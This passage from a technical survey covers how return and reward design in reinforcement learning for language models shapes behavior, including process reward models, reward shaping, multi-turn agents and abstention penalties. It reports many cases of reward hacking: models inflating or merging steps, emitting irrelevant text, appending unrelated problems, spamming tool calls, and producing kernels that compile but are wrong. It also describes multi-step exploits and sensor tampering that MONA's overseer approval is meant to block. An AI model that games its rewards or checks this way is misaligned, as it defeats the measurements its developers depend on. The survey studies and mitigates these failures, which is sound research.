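The fraction is a softmax of the negative scores, so low scores receive most of the weight. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest-scoring step and the sum becomes the minimum score.

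At the temperature of 0.1 that Cheng and colleagues used, the result is only approximately a minimum. If the worst step scores 0.5, adding ten steps that score 0.6 raises the total from 0.50 to 0.58. Extra steps can therefore still raise the total slightly, but never above the highest step score in the solution. If one step is clearly wrong and scores −0.5, adding ten steps that score 0.9 makes almost no difference.

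Using the exact minimum of the step scores as the return slightly favors solutions with fewer steps if the PRM makes mistakes. Suppose it wrongly gives a low score to 5% of correct steps. A flawless 5-step solution then has a 77% chance of receiving no low scores, compared with only 36% for a flawless 20-step solution.

Cheng and colleagues illustrate the difference with a problem about rotating a complex number. The model's solution had three planning steps and six calculation steps, some of them wrong. With the sum as the return, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six calculation steps had negative ones. Training on these returns would make planning more likely and calculation less likely. With the transformed scores (at a temperature of 1), all nine returns were negative, and the lowest was at the first wrong step.

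Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with the return defined as either the sum or the minimum of the step rewards, using the same PRM. With the sum, training collapsed at training step 25, both with process rewards alone and with a verifier's reward added. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks was around 30%, down from 39.5% before training. The runs with the minimum were still stable after 200 steps. This is good evidence that the definition of the return caused the collapse, though the two returns also differ in scale. A sum over many steps is much larger than a minimum, so it outweighs the verifier's reward and the KL penalty more easily. Scaling the summed rewards down to the same average size as the minimum would separate the two effects.

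The researchers then used the minimum on three base models. The combined version gave process rewards on all of the roughly 8,000 problems and a verifier's reward on a tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy in percent at each run's best checkpoint.

| Base model | Before | Verifier only | PRM only | PRM and some verifier rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
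| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nearly all of the combined version's lead comes from the small AMC 2023 test. Without that test, the three trained versions average 45.3, 45.4 and 46.0. The lead is more convincing for the other two models. Training with process rewards was also faster, matching the verifier-only run's accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the steps.

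### Three ways to exploit a process reward model

Cheng and colleagues observed three kinds of failure, each with a different cause. In the first, the model plans without solving anything. The sum encourages this in the rotation example, because plans score well and contain few checkable claims.

In the second, the model writes its entire solution as one very long step. The cause was a baseline that the researchers tried and rejected. It subtracted the other responses' average reward per step from every step's reward, so a response with more steps had more subtracted. Suppose the average is 0.1 and two responses each have transformed rewards totaling 0.6. A one-step response has an advantage of 0.5, while a 12-step response has an advantage of −0.6 at its first step. If the average were negative, the same baseline would favor more steps.

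This preference is an update bias, because the two responses have the same return. A valid baseline cannot depend on what the model does next, but here the total subtracted depends on how many more steps it writes. PURE instead subtracts a single amount from each token's return, however many steps the response has.

In the third failure, the model writes something irrelevant, such as "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing at all. A PRM that reads from left to right scores such a step before the rest of the response, so the score can't reflect the missing solution, and the step itself contains no mistake. Using the minimum step reward as the return makes this worse in one respect, because a response that doesn't attempt a solution has no bad step to lower the return. With process rewards alone, the failure appeared even with the minimum, at training step 270 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Adding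 a verifier's reward on a tenth of the problems prevented it.

Training can collapse even with a verifier. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards for Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed at step 365. Four steps earlier, the verifier had begun to accept long, highly repetitive responses as correct, and the process reward model did not penalize the repetition.

### Fractions and division by the number of steps

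In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) compared four reward formulas on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they had first trained to put each step between tags. Their process reward model writes an explanation and a mark for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. They trained with GRPO and measured average accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

| Formula | Role of the step marks | Observed exploitation | Accuracy |
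|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Advantage | Removes credit or blame where mark and result disagree | Step inflation | 44.0% |
| Global Step-Reward | Each step earns ±1 divided by the number of steps | Step reduction | 41.2% |
| Process-Aware | None, only the verdict counts | Unrelated solved problems added at the end | 41.1% |
| Step-Augmented | Fraction of correct steps makes up 40% of the reward | Step inflation | Lowest |

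The AIME tests are small, so Selective Advantage's lead of about 3 points is modest. Rahman and colleagues saw the model exploit Selective Advantage and Global Step-Reward in runs without step penalties, and they used the penalties to fix this. The accuracies for those two formulas presumably come from runs with the penalties. Strict format rules stopped the model from appending unrelated problems.

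**The fraction of correct steps** is part of the Step-Augmented reward, $0.4\,k/n + 0.6\,y$, where $k$ of the $n$ steps are correct and $y$ is 1 for a favorable verdict and 0 otherwise. If a wrong solution has 4 correct steps out of 5, splitting the correct work into smaller steps so that 19 of 20 are correct raises the reward from 0.32 to 0.38. As with a mild discount, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can turn this small gain into a strong preference for more steps.

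The average number of steps and the training reward rose together. Rahman and colleagues show two solutions to a problem about number bases, both with the correct answer of 70. The model used 19 steps at training step 80 and 39 at training step 270, including nine for a conversion that had previously taken two. If the PRM marked every step correct, both solutions would earn the same reward, so the extra steps help on this problem only by reducing the effect of a correct step being marked wrong. One such error would give a reward of 18/19, or 0.947, for the shorter solution and 38/39, or 0.974, for the longer one. The model may also have learned to split steps on problems it got wrong and then started doing so on all problems.

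**Selective Advantage** first gives every token the usual GRPO advantage, based on the verdict on the final answer. It then sets the advantage to zero for steps marked wrong in successful responses and for steps marked correct in unsuccessful ones. The aim is to avoid penalizing good steps for a bad result. But a step marked correct can now only gain probability. The same is true of the decision to begin another such step, while the decision to stop with a wrong answer is still penalized.

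That asymmetry may explain why, without a penalty, the number of steps grew throughout training. Rahman and colleagues add that the PRM had trouble judging long solutions and marked few of their steps wrong. As a result, training discourages almost none of the steps in a long, unsuccessful response.

**Dividing by the step count** led the model to use fewer steps rather than more. Global Step-Reward, a formula from earlier work, gives each correct step in a response with $K$ steps a reward of $1/K$ and each wrong step $-1/K$. The model learned to put its whole solution between one pair of tags. This is called step reduction, where the model merges its work into fewer steps because this raises the return. The PRM still split the text into several steps, but it usually marked the first as correct, which was enough to earn the full reward.

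Rahman and colleagues attribute the merging to dilution, since a single correct step earns 1 and each of nine correct steps earns only 1/9. But the nine rewards also add up to 1. If there is a mistake, splitting even increases the sum, as it does the fraction.

The preference for one step appears only when the method standardizes the rewards by subtracting the average over all steps in the group and dividing by the standard deviation. Each step's advantage is then the sum of the standardized rewards from that step onward. In a group of two flawless responses, one with a single step and one with nine, the ten step rewards average 0.2 and have a standard deviation of 0.267. The single step has an advantage of +3. Each of the nine steps has a standardized reward of −0.33, so the first of them has an advantage of −3. This is the same update bias as in PURE's rejected baseline. The step rewards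 contribute only a fifth of the final advantage, but they are the only part that differs between the two responses when both verdicts are favorable.

Standardizing each response's total instead would remove this effect, but the total would still reward splitting steps around a mistake. A penalty per step can offset step inflation, but it needs careful tuning because too large a penalty will cause the model to merge steps.

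### Paying only for changes in a potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) gave a general solution in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which studied shaping, the practice of adding rewards along the way to guide learning. Klassen's (2016) slides about the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a well-known failure in which a simulated cyclist learned to ride in circles because its designers had rewarded it for moving towards the goal but had not penalized it for moving away.

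The solution is to give every state a number, called its potential $\Phi$, and pay only for changes in it. If $s_k$ is the text after $k$ steps, the extra reward for the next step is

$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)$$

Over a response of $K$ steps, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes, meaning that everything cancels except the two ends:

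$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\gamma^k F_k = \gamma^K\,\Phi(s_K) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every response to a prompt starts from the same potential, $\Phi(s_0)$, so if the potential at the end is zero, the extra rewards cannot change which response has the highest return. Ng and colleagues proved that rewards of this form preserve the best policy, and that no other form guarantees this for every task.

In the following example, the potential is the estimated chance of success and $\gamma = 1$.

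| Point in the response | Potential | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.3 | |
| Step 1 sets up an equation | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| Step 2 restates it | 0.5 | 0 |
| Step 3 makes a sign error | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Step 4 corrects the error | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Step 5 solves the equation and ends | 0 (by rule) | −0.5 |

The extra rewards add up to −0.3. Leaving out steps 2 to 4 gives +0.2 − 0.5, which is also −0.3. Restating the equation adds no reward, and the model gains nothing by making a mistake and then correcting it. A verifier's reward of 1 for the right answer raises both totals to 0.7.

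The potential does not have to be accurate. If a PRM greatly overrates filler, the model would receive extra reward when the filler raises the potential and lose the same amount by the end. An inaccurate potential can still distort training if the update gives little weight to distant rewards, much as a wrong value estimate does when λ is below 1.

### How the guarantee fails

The rule that the potential must be zero at the end is easy to break. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) showed that a potential above zero there can reverse which ending has the higher return. In its example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, the first ending has the higher return whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1.

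A PRM scores finished text just as it scores partial text, so a developer has to set the final potential to zero explicitly. Otherwise the final score stays in the return. Extra steps still earn nothing in themselves, but an empty response that the PRM rates highly can earn a bonus. Grześ's rule also applies to episodes that end at a time limit. If a response hits the length limit when its estimated chance of success is 0.6, that 0.6 stays in the return unless the code resets the potential to zero.

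*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a learned score of reasoning quality as its potential and sets the prompt's potential to zero. The shaping rewards then add up to the score of the complete response, so the method doesn't need to score intermediate steps. The paper presents this as a way to preserve the best policy. By Grześ's analysis, however, a nonzero potential at the end of a response can change how responses are ranked, such as by favoring one correct response over another.

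The discount in the shaping reward must also match the discount in the return. If the shaping reward is $\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)$ but the return is discounted, the potentials no longer cancel, and the model receives a small extra reward for every step it spends at a high potential. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes a related distinction between repeated and one-time bonuses in rewards that a language model writes. Bonuses that repeat at every step can favor longer episodes or a delayed ending. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, but it can still change which behavior is best.

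Correct shaping has no effect when RLOO and GRPO compute one advantage from the whole return, as they normally do, because it adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every response in the group and the baseline removes it. To benefit from shaping, a developer has to give each step its own advantage. But if the method then subtracts the average reward per step from each step's reward, the extra rewards no longer telescope to the same total for every response, and step inflation returns. In the example above, the five-step and two-step versions both have extra rewards totaling −0.3, an average of −0.086 over the seven steps. After subtraction, the totals are +0.13 for the longer version and −0.13 for the shorter one.

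Gao and colleagues' second remedy, Delta, also telescopes, but in an unusual direction. Each step earns its own score minus the next step's, with the last step's score treated as zero. The process rewards for a response with at least two steps therefore add up to the first step's score, regardless of how many steps follow.

The update for each step uses the rewards from that step onward rather than that total. A high score for one step reduces the reward of the step before it, so the reduction is not part of the high-scoring step's own return. Each step except the last therefore gets credit for its own score, while ending the response gets none. In theory this still favors continuing, by at most 1 at each decision, compared with a reward of 5 for a right answer. Training was stable in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the effect was evidently too weak to do serious harm.

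A group of responses also contains some information about steps, even without a PRM. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) observes that responses to the same prompt often begin with the same tokens. Suppose three of the four responses in the running example share an opening, and one of the three is correct. Their advantages of +1, −1 and −1 add up to −1, so training makes the opening less likely. This is the same as scoring the opening by its success rate of 1/3, which is below the group's average of 1/2, and counting that score three times, once for each response.

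These implied scores never accumulate over steps, so they don't reward extra steps. Sullivan and Koller regard the repeated counting as a flaw, because a common opening can dominate the update and make even a successful response less likely. Their correction improved accuracy and roughly halved training time. But the true gradient also weights each opening by how often the model writes it, so removing that weight introduces a bias, even if the bias is useful.

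### Recent methods that pay for progress

Several methods from 2026 use the idea of a potential but change the best policy on purpose. One reason is that an objective that preserves the original preferences also preserves their indifference to wasted tokens. This was the motive for the length discount in SHAPE, the method from Ai and colleagues. Write $\Delta_k$ for the gain in the estimated chance of success over segment $k$, and $\gamma_k$ for that segment's length discount. The shaping reward is then

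$$\gamma_k\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k) = \gamma_k\,\Delta_k - (1-\gamma_k)\,\Phi(s_k)$$

The last term penalizes length, and the penalty is higher when success is already likely. Splitting a segment barely changes the total penalty, because each half receives about half of it. The penalty stops growing once a segment reaches a set length, which would favor very long segments if the model could choose the boundaries. The method places boundaries where the model is uncertain about the next token, a rule that is harder to exploit than tags.

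SHAPE builds on an earlier method, meta reinforcement fine-tuning (MRT), which adds a bonus proportional to $R - \Phi(s_k)$, the final result minus the chance of success before the segment. Ai and colleagues argue that this encourages a model to enter states where success is unlikely, because the bonus for eventual success is larger from those states.

On average, the formula doesn't give the model an incentive to take needless detours. $\Phi(s_k)$ depends on text written before the segment begins, so subtracting it acts as a baseline. The segment that starts a detour begins from a higher potential and gets a smaller bonus. If MRT does produce needless detours, the more likely cause is noise in the estimates or the way the update weights segments.

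MRT, the method without a length discount in the earlier comparison on Qwen3-4B, again achieved most of SHAPE's token saving over GRPO on two models with 1.5 billion parameters. But SHAPE scored 2.8 and 2.3 points higher than MRT on these models.

Departing from the classical rule can also let a model learn from attempts that all fail. *Tev* (2026) gives long tasks a potential that measures progress and equals 1 exactly when the verifier accepts the result. Because the final potential stays in the return, a failed attempt that got further has a higher return than one that got less far, but any successful attempt still outranks any failed one. The model cannot raise its return by undoing and repeating its work, because each loss of progress lowers the potential again.

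Crediting the correct part of a failed solution is riskier, because a model could gain by padding that part if its tokens had a positive advantage. *Cliff* uses a judge to find the first mistake in a wrong response and treats the text before and after it differently. The method subtracts an offset of about 0.05 from each token's advantage, and the paper derives that padding gains nothing if the credit for correct text in a wrong response is no larger than this offset. The main experiments give no such credit. The paper also argues that a longer correct part is harmful only if the added text is padding, since the method should encourage real reasoning that gets further before it fails.

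Developers can also limit process rewards to the early part of training. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing model received process rewards for inspecting and reflecting on its work. When the weight on these rewards was fixed, the process rewards kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell, because the model kept gathering evidence and often stopped without producing a final result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 largely prevented this. The average score was then 0.568, only slightly above the 0.559 from training on outcomes alone.

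## Returns over several turns and tool calls

A language model working as an agent solves a task over several turns. In each turn it reasons and then either calls a tool, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, or gives its final answer. The tool's output becomes part of the text that the model reads next. Developers normally exclude this output from the loss because the model didn't write it.

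The model can choose to answer at any turn, so training can change the number of turns as well as the length of a single response. The effect depends on whether the discount applies per turn or per token, whether rewards come at every turn or only at the end, and whether a turn gets credit for later rewards.

### A task solved in 3 or 9 turns

Suppose a model can solve a task in 3 turns or in 9. Every turn except the last makes one valid tool call, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The table gives the return from the first turn for both solutions and for an attempt that fails after 9 turns.

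| Return | Solved in 3 turns | Solved in 9 turns | Failed after 9 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final reward, γ = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Final reward, γ = 0.9 per turn | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Final reward plus 0.1 per valid call, γ = 1 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Final reward plus 0.1 per valid call, γ = 0.9 per turn | 1 | 1 | 0.57 |

If only the final reward counts, the number of turns doesn't affect a solution's return at γ = 1, but solutions with fewer turns get a higher return at γ = 0.9. The bonus rewards extra turns, and at γ = 1 a failed attempt with 13 calls would earn 1.3, more than the 3-turn solution.

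When both are applied, the bonus and the discount cancel exactly for correct answers, as they do whenever the bonus equals $(1-\gamma)R$, where $R$ is the final reward. A larger bonus would favor extra turns. But a model that can't solve the task still earns more with every call.

A discount per turn also doesn't depend on how long each turn is, so a model can avoid it by packing more reasoning into fewer turns. A discount per token would prevent this but make long actions look worse than short ones. At γ = 0.99 per token, credit passed back through a 100-token action shrinks by 63%. *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024) therefore discounts only between actions, and describes discounting within them as theoretically flawed.

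### Experiments with a discount per turn

*GEM* (2025), a collection of training environments for agents, includes a game in which the model must find a number from 1 to 50. After each guess, it learns whether the number is higher or lower. Smaller discount factors led a 1.7-billion-parameter model to use fewer turns and approach binary search. (The paper gives the optimum as $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 turns. Binary search actually averages 4.9, because a correct guess ends the game early.)

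*GEM* also describes this incentive as incompatible with GRPO. GRPO normally assigns one advantage to a whole attempt, so it can't use a different discounted return for each turn. But a developer can still discount the reward for the whole attempt, as Ayoub and colleagues did with reasoning tokens.

Discounting can lower task completion when hard tasks need many turns. In *ProCredit*, raising γ from 0.95 to 1 increased task completion by about 3, 10 and 13 points for three models. At γ = 0.95, attempts were 9% shorter than GRPO's for a 4-billion-parameter model and 20% shorter for a 9-billion-parameter one. At γ = 1, they were about as long as GRPO's.

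A low γ can also hurt performance by leaving early turns with almost no credit. At γ = 0.8, a step 20 places before the end receives about 1% of the final reward. *Back to the Definition* (2026) tested values from 0.8 to 0.99 on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online store. As γ increased over that range, scores rose from 95.6 to 96.9 on ALFWorld and from 76.3 to 81.0 on WebShop, although 0.95 did slightly worse than 0.9 on WebShop.

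*Progress-SQL* (2026) found that discounting helped in training a model to turn questions into database queries. Without a discount, the number of turns first fell and then rebounded to a high level, and accuracy dropped. The model could correct its queries over several turns in training but had only one turn in the test, so it helped that the discount rewarded getting the query right the first time.

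The effect of γ also depends on which rewards it multiplies. *Learning to Explore* (2026) rewards agents for gathering information and varies γ from 0.5 to 1. The average number of steps rose with γ in every environment, and near γ = 1 the agents gathered redundant information. A high γ favored extra steps here because it discounted the rewards for those steps less.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) describes a commercial research agent that averages 23 steps per task. In a correct attempt with $T$ steps, step $i$ receives

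$$r\,\gamma^{T-i}$$

where $r$ is the outcome reward. Early steps therefore earn more in a shorter attempt, while the last step earns the full reward at any length. The discount applies only to correct attempts, so it can't make long failures less costly than short ones.

Moonshot AI says the discount encourages shorter exploration, but gives neither the value of γ nor a comparison with γ = 1. More steps were sometimes useful. The model used 30% more iterations and performed better when the developers trained it with a system that discards unneeded documents from its context.

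### Credit for improving earlier work

Some tasks produce a result at every turn. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write CUDA kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and to improve them after seeing test results. A correct kernel scores 0.3 plus its speed relative to a standard implementation, and an incorrect one scores 0.

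Suppose the first kernel is wrong, the second is correct but runs at half the standard speed, and the third runs at 1.2 times the standard speed. The table shows four ways to give credit to each turn.

| Turn | Own score | Best score in the attempt | Discounted sum, γ = 0.4 | Discounted maximum, γ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

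Baronio and colleagues rejected the first two. Using only a turn's own score gives no credit for a poor kernel that leads to a good one, and using the best score ignores what each turn contributed. They then compared the sum and the maximum at γ = 0.4 and 0.8. The model trained with the sum at γ = 0.4 improved most over eight turns, although its first attempts were weaker. At γ = 0.8, the second turn in the example would have a return of 2.0, higher than that of the turn that wrote the best kernel.

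The sum would encourage extra turns if the model could choose when to stop, because each additional correct kernel increases it. In the final training run, each attempt had exactly four turns, which removed this incentive. The multi-turn model solved 82% of test tasks, the same as a model trained on single turns, but its best kernels averaged 1.10 times the standard speed, compared with 0.85 for the single-turn model. The speed gain comes from the whole multi-turn method, including practice with feedback, and not only from the choice of return.

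When the researchers also rewarded kernels for the intermediate steps of compiling or running, the model over-optimized for these steps and produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong results.

### Rewards for tool calls

Rewarding a model for making the right tool calls can also teach it to make many wrong ones. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions that need an average of 3.15 calls. One version of the reward measured recall, the fraction of the required calls that the model made, so an extra call could raise the reward but never lower it.

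After 100 training steps, the model made 18.33 tool calls per question, half of them repeats. In 97% of attempts, it used up its budget without answering. The reward didn't depend on the final answer, so the model wasn't penalized for failing to give one.

Dariani and colleagues fixed this with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the fraction of the calls made that were required. If a question needs three calls, making exactly those three gives an F1 score of 1. Making nine calls that include them lowers the score to 0.5, while recall stays at 1. Models trained with three versions of the F1 reward made between 3.06 and 3.16 calls on average and always finished. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) also discourages extra calls, by penalizing those above a budget, which is six for a task that needs four.

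A bonus given only once per attempt can't reward repeated tool calls, but it can still encourage useless or harmful ones. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, plus 0.1 if the model used a tool. Using the tool then raises the expected return even if it lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%, because 0.55 × 1.1 is 0.605, compared with 0.60 without the tool. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, tested a bonus of this size with a tool for zooming into images. The bonus increased both the calls that corrected wrong answers and the calls that spoiled right ones.

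In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) measured the effect of a similar one-time bonus. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a zoom tool on 1,200 questions about the spatial layout of photographs. The model initially used the tool in about 20% of attempts.

| Training | Attempts using the tool at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 2% | 59.2% |
| Bonus for correct answers that used the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
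| Tool unavailable | 0% | 58.1% |
| No bonus, but a term that encourages varied output | 3% | 62.9% |

With the bonus, the model always used the tool, but its accuracy rose by less than one point. Midway through training, it zoomed in about three times as often per question as the model without the bonus, but mostly on similar parts of the image. On a second benchmark, accuracy was 74.5% with the bonus and 76.7% without it.

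It is harder to explain why tool use fell without a bonus. Kim and colleagues used token averaging and excluded attempts that exceeded the turn limit, so neither division by length nor a penalty for running out of turns caused the drop. They suspect that training favors direct answers because these are shorter and less variable, but they did not isolate the cause.

A reward can also suppress tool use by mistake. An early formula in *S1-VL* (2026) gave a perfect tool score to attempts with no calls, and the model stopped calling tools. The revised formula gives zero for no calls, a full score for one, and a lower score with each further call, plus a bonus for using any tool. This kept the model from abandoning tools, but it also rewards a call on questions that need none.

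Penalizing specific bad calls avoids rewarding calls in general. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) uses another language model to judge whether each call was necessary, and penalizes only the unnecessary ones. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) addresses a process reward for repeatedly fixing and retrying code, which an agent could earn by running the same test command several times. It gives each call −1 if the call matches a known bad pattern, such as consecutive repetition, and 0 otherwise. Extra calls can't raise this part of the return, but they can still earn the original process reward if they evade the checks.

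### Returns that count only the current turn

Setting γ to 0 gives each turn only its own score, an approach Baronio and colleagues rejected. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a modified version of it for safety in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, 2025), to stop a model from learning to exploit its reward through a multi-step plan.

Suppose a model writes tests in its first turn and code in its second, and earns a reward if the code passes. An ordinary return credits the first turn with the later pass, so training favors weak tests. Under *MONA*, the first turn gets no credit for the pass. An overseer judges the tests instead, and the return for turn $t$ is

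$$G_t = r_t + a_t$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $a_t$ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the turn improved future prospects. The model can still learn to prepare for later turns, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as useful.

*MONA* includes experiments on two-step language model tasks about delegated oversight and hidden reasoning, and on longer gridworld tasks about sensor tampering. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to exploit the reward over several steps, whereas agents trained with MONA did not.

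The drawback is that the model can't learn a good strategy if its early steps look useless to the overseer. The loss in performance therefore depends on the overseer's foresight. When a model writes kernels without any approval and each turn is rewarded only by its own score, a failed kernel that leads to a fast one gets no credit.

A single-turn return can still affect the number of turns. With a bonus of 0.1 per call and no approval, a model earns more on average by answering as soon as its chance of being right exceeds 10%. To prevent this, approval must make useful calls worth more than a premature answer. If the overseer overrates calls, the model will keep making them, even without planning to collect approval later. *MONA* acknowledges that such single-step exploits remain possible, and treats them as easier to fix.

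### Spreading credit over turns and tokens

Applying λ at every token makes the final reward fade especially quickly in agent training. With λ = 0.95 and nine turns of 300 tokens each, almost none of that reward reaches the first turn directly. Applying λ once per turn instead lets 66% of it through.

*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses one decay rate between turns and another between tokens within a turn. Even a version that gave every token in a turn the same advantage beat PPO with token-level GAE on all six measures of search performance, though each setting was run only once. Assigning credit within turns improved the results further.

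*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the opposite result. Token-level estimates scored 89.8 and 66.8 on two tests, compared with 87.3 and 62.8 for the better turn-level version. The paper's λ depends on the length of the attempt, which may have removed the main weakness of token-level estimates.

The averaging rule also matters more when attempts vary widely in length. In *EviRover*, Fan, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to search the web and inspect images before locating or counting objects. They chose sequence averaging because token averaging lets a few long attempts dominate an update. They measure this concentration with an effective number of attempts, which is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each attempt's share of the total weight. If three attempts have 3 turns each, one has 9, and all turns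 are equally long, the shares under token averaging are 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2. The effective number is then 3, compared with 4 under sequence averaging.

Token averaging gives positive and negative advantages unequal total weight. Fan and colleagues also object to this, but as with single responses, the imbalance isn't an error in itself. Sequence averaging discourages each turn of a failed 9-turn attempt only a third as strongly as each turn of a failed 3-turn attempt. Fan and colleagues argue from formulas and do not compare the two rules experimentally.

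Ma, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Much, Then Where*, average over the tokens of each action first and then over actions. An action here is the command that the agent sends to its environment, and the reasoning before it stays under token averaging. They measured how much weight actions of different lengths received on ALFWorld with their method:

| Action length | Weight, token averaging | Weight, action averaging |
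|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 tokens | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 7–10 tokens | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 11–16 tokens | 1.17 | 1.00 |
| 17 tokens or more | 1.35 | 1.00 |

According to the paper's text, the longest actions carried 1.35 times the weight of the shortest, but its own figures give a ratio of 1.35/0.95, or about 1.42. The value of 1.35 is relative to action averaging, and the longest actions carried only about 1.2 times the average of the four groups. Even 1.42 is surprisingly low, because the paper's derivation implies that weight is proportional to the number of tokens, which would make the ratio nearly 3 or more.

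Action averaging raised success rates in every comparison, over three training runs each. For the paper's method, the rate rose from 90.3% to 92.0% on ALFWorld, from 80.4% to 82.4% on WebShop and from 45.1% to 48.9% on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. An earlier method gained 1.3 to 2.4 percentage points. Ma and colleagues do not report whether action averaging changed the number of turns.

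Dividing by action length biases updates in the same way as dividing by response length: it favors shorter commands among good ones and longer commands among bad ones. This probably matters little on ALFWorld, where the environment largely fixes the wording of commands. It could matter more for agents whose actions are programs or search queries, which a model can pad freely.

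## Confidence, hedging and the scale of rewards

The return can also affect how sure a model sounds. A model may hedge (express doubt or decline to answer) more or less often than its knowledge warrants. Any probabilities it states may be poorly calibrated, so that events it rates at 70% happen much more or less often than 70% of the time.

Current models hedge too little to flag most of their mistakes. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge was only a weak warning. When a question left out information the model needed, only 5.7% of attempted answers stated an assumption or noted the gap. These figures come from finished models, so they cannot show which part of training is responsible. Possible causes include the outcome reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and reward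 models that give uncertain wording low scores.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a verifier gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected return of 0.05, while abstaining returns 0. Guessing is never worse than abstaining, so a model that maximizes this reward exactly will always guess.

A penalty $c$ for wrong answers changes this if abstaining still earns 0. When the chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected return of $p - c(1-p)$, which is positive only if

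$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 50% at $c = 1$, 91% at $c = 10$ and 95% at $c = 20$.

To encourage abstention, a reward scheme must score "I don't know" higher than a wrong answer, so negative scores alone are not enough. In Fatemi and colleagues' scheme, an unboxed "I don't know" scored lower than any boxed guess.

A discount doesn't change the confidence threshold for answering if right and wrong answers are equally long, because it multiplies both terms of $p - c(1-p)$ by the same factor. A penalty per token raises the threshold. With $c = 1$ and a penalty of 0.001 per token, an 800-token answer loses about 0.8 more reward than an immediate "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected return only when $p$ is above 90%.

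### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested this scheme, which they call Reinforced Hesitation, in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Each run used a different penalty, from 0 to 20, and the prompt allowed the model to answer "I don't know".

Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it solved 77.5% and abstained on 19.5%, so the remaining 3% of answers were wrong or malformed. Models trained with penalties of 1 to 5 abstained on 5% to 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% to 95% of the harder ones, so they had learned to tell which puzzles they were likely to get wrong.

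The model trained with a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on every puzzle, which was not the best response to that penalty. The model trained with a penalty of 10 earned an average reward of 0.559 when scored with a penalty of 20, whereas constant abstention earns 0. Early in training, the model was probably right less than 95% of the time, so abstaining had a higher expected reward than answering on every puzzle. Once every response in a group is "I don't know", the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing more from that prompt. The run with a penalty of 10 nearly failed in the same way. Its abstention rate on easier puzzles reached 97% around step 80, then fell to 10% by step 300.

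On the harder problems in MATH, Qwen3.5-4B showed a more gradual trade-off:

| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | ≈ 0 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34% |

These results fit the thresholds. If the model trained without a penalty is a fair guide to how the others would have answered, the model trained at $c = 1$ would have correctly answered about 16% of the questions it abstained on, well below its threshold of 50%. The model trained at $c = 10$ would have correctly answered about 75%, below its threshold of 91%. It therefore gave up about three correct answers for every error it avoided, which is worthwhile only if errors do serious harm.

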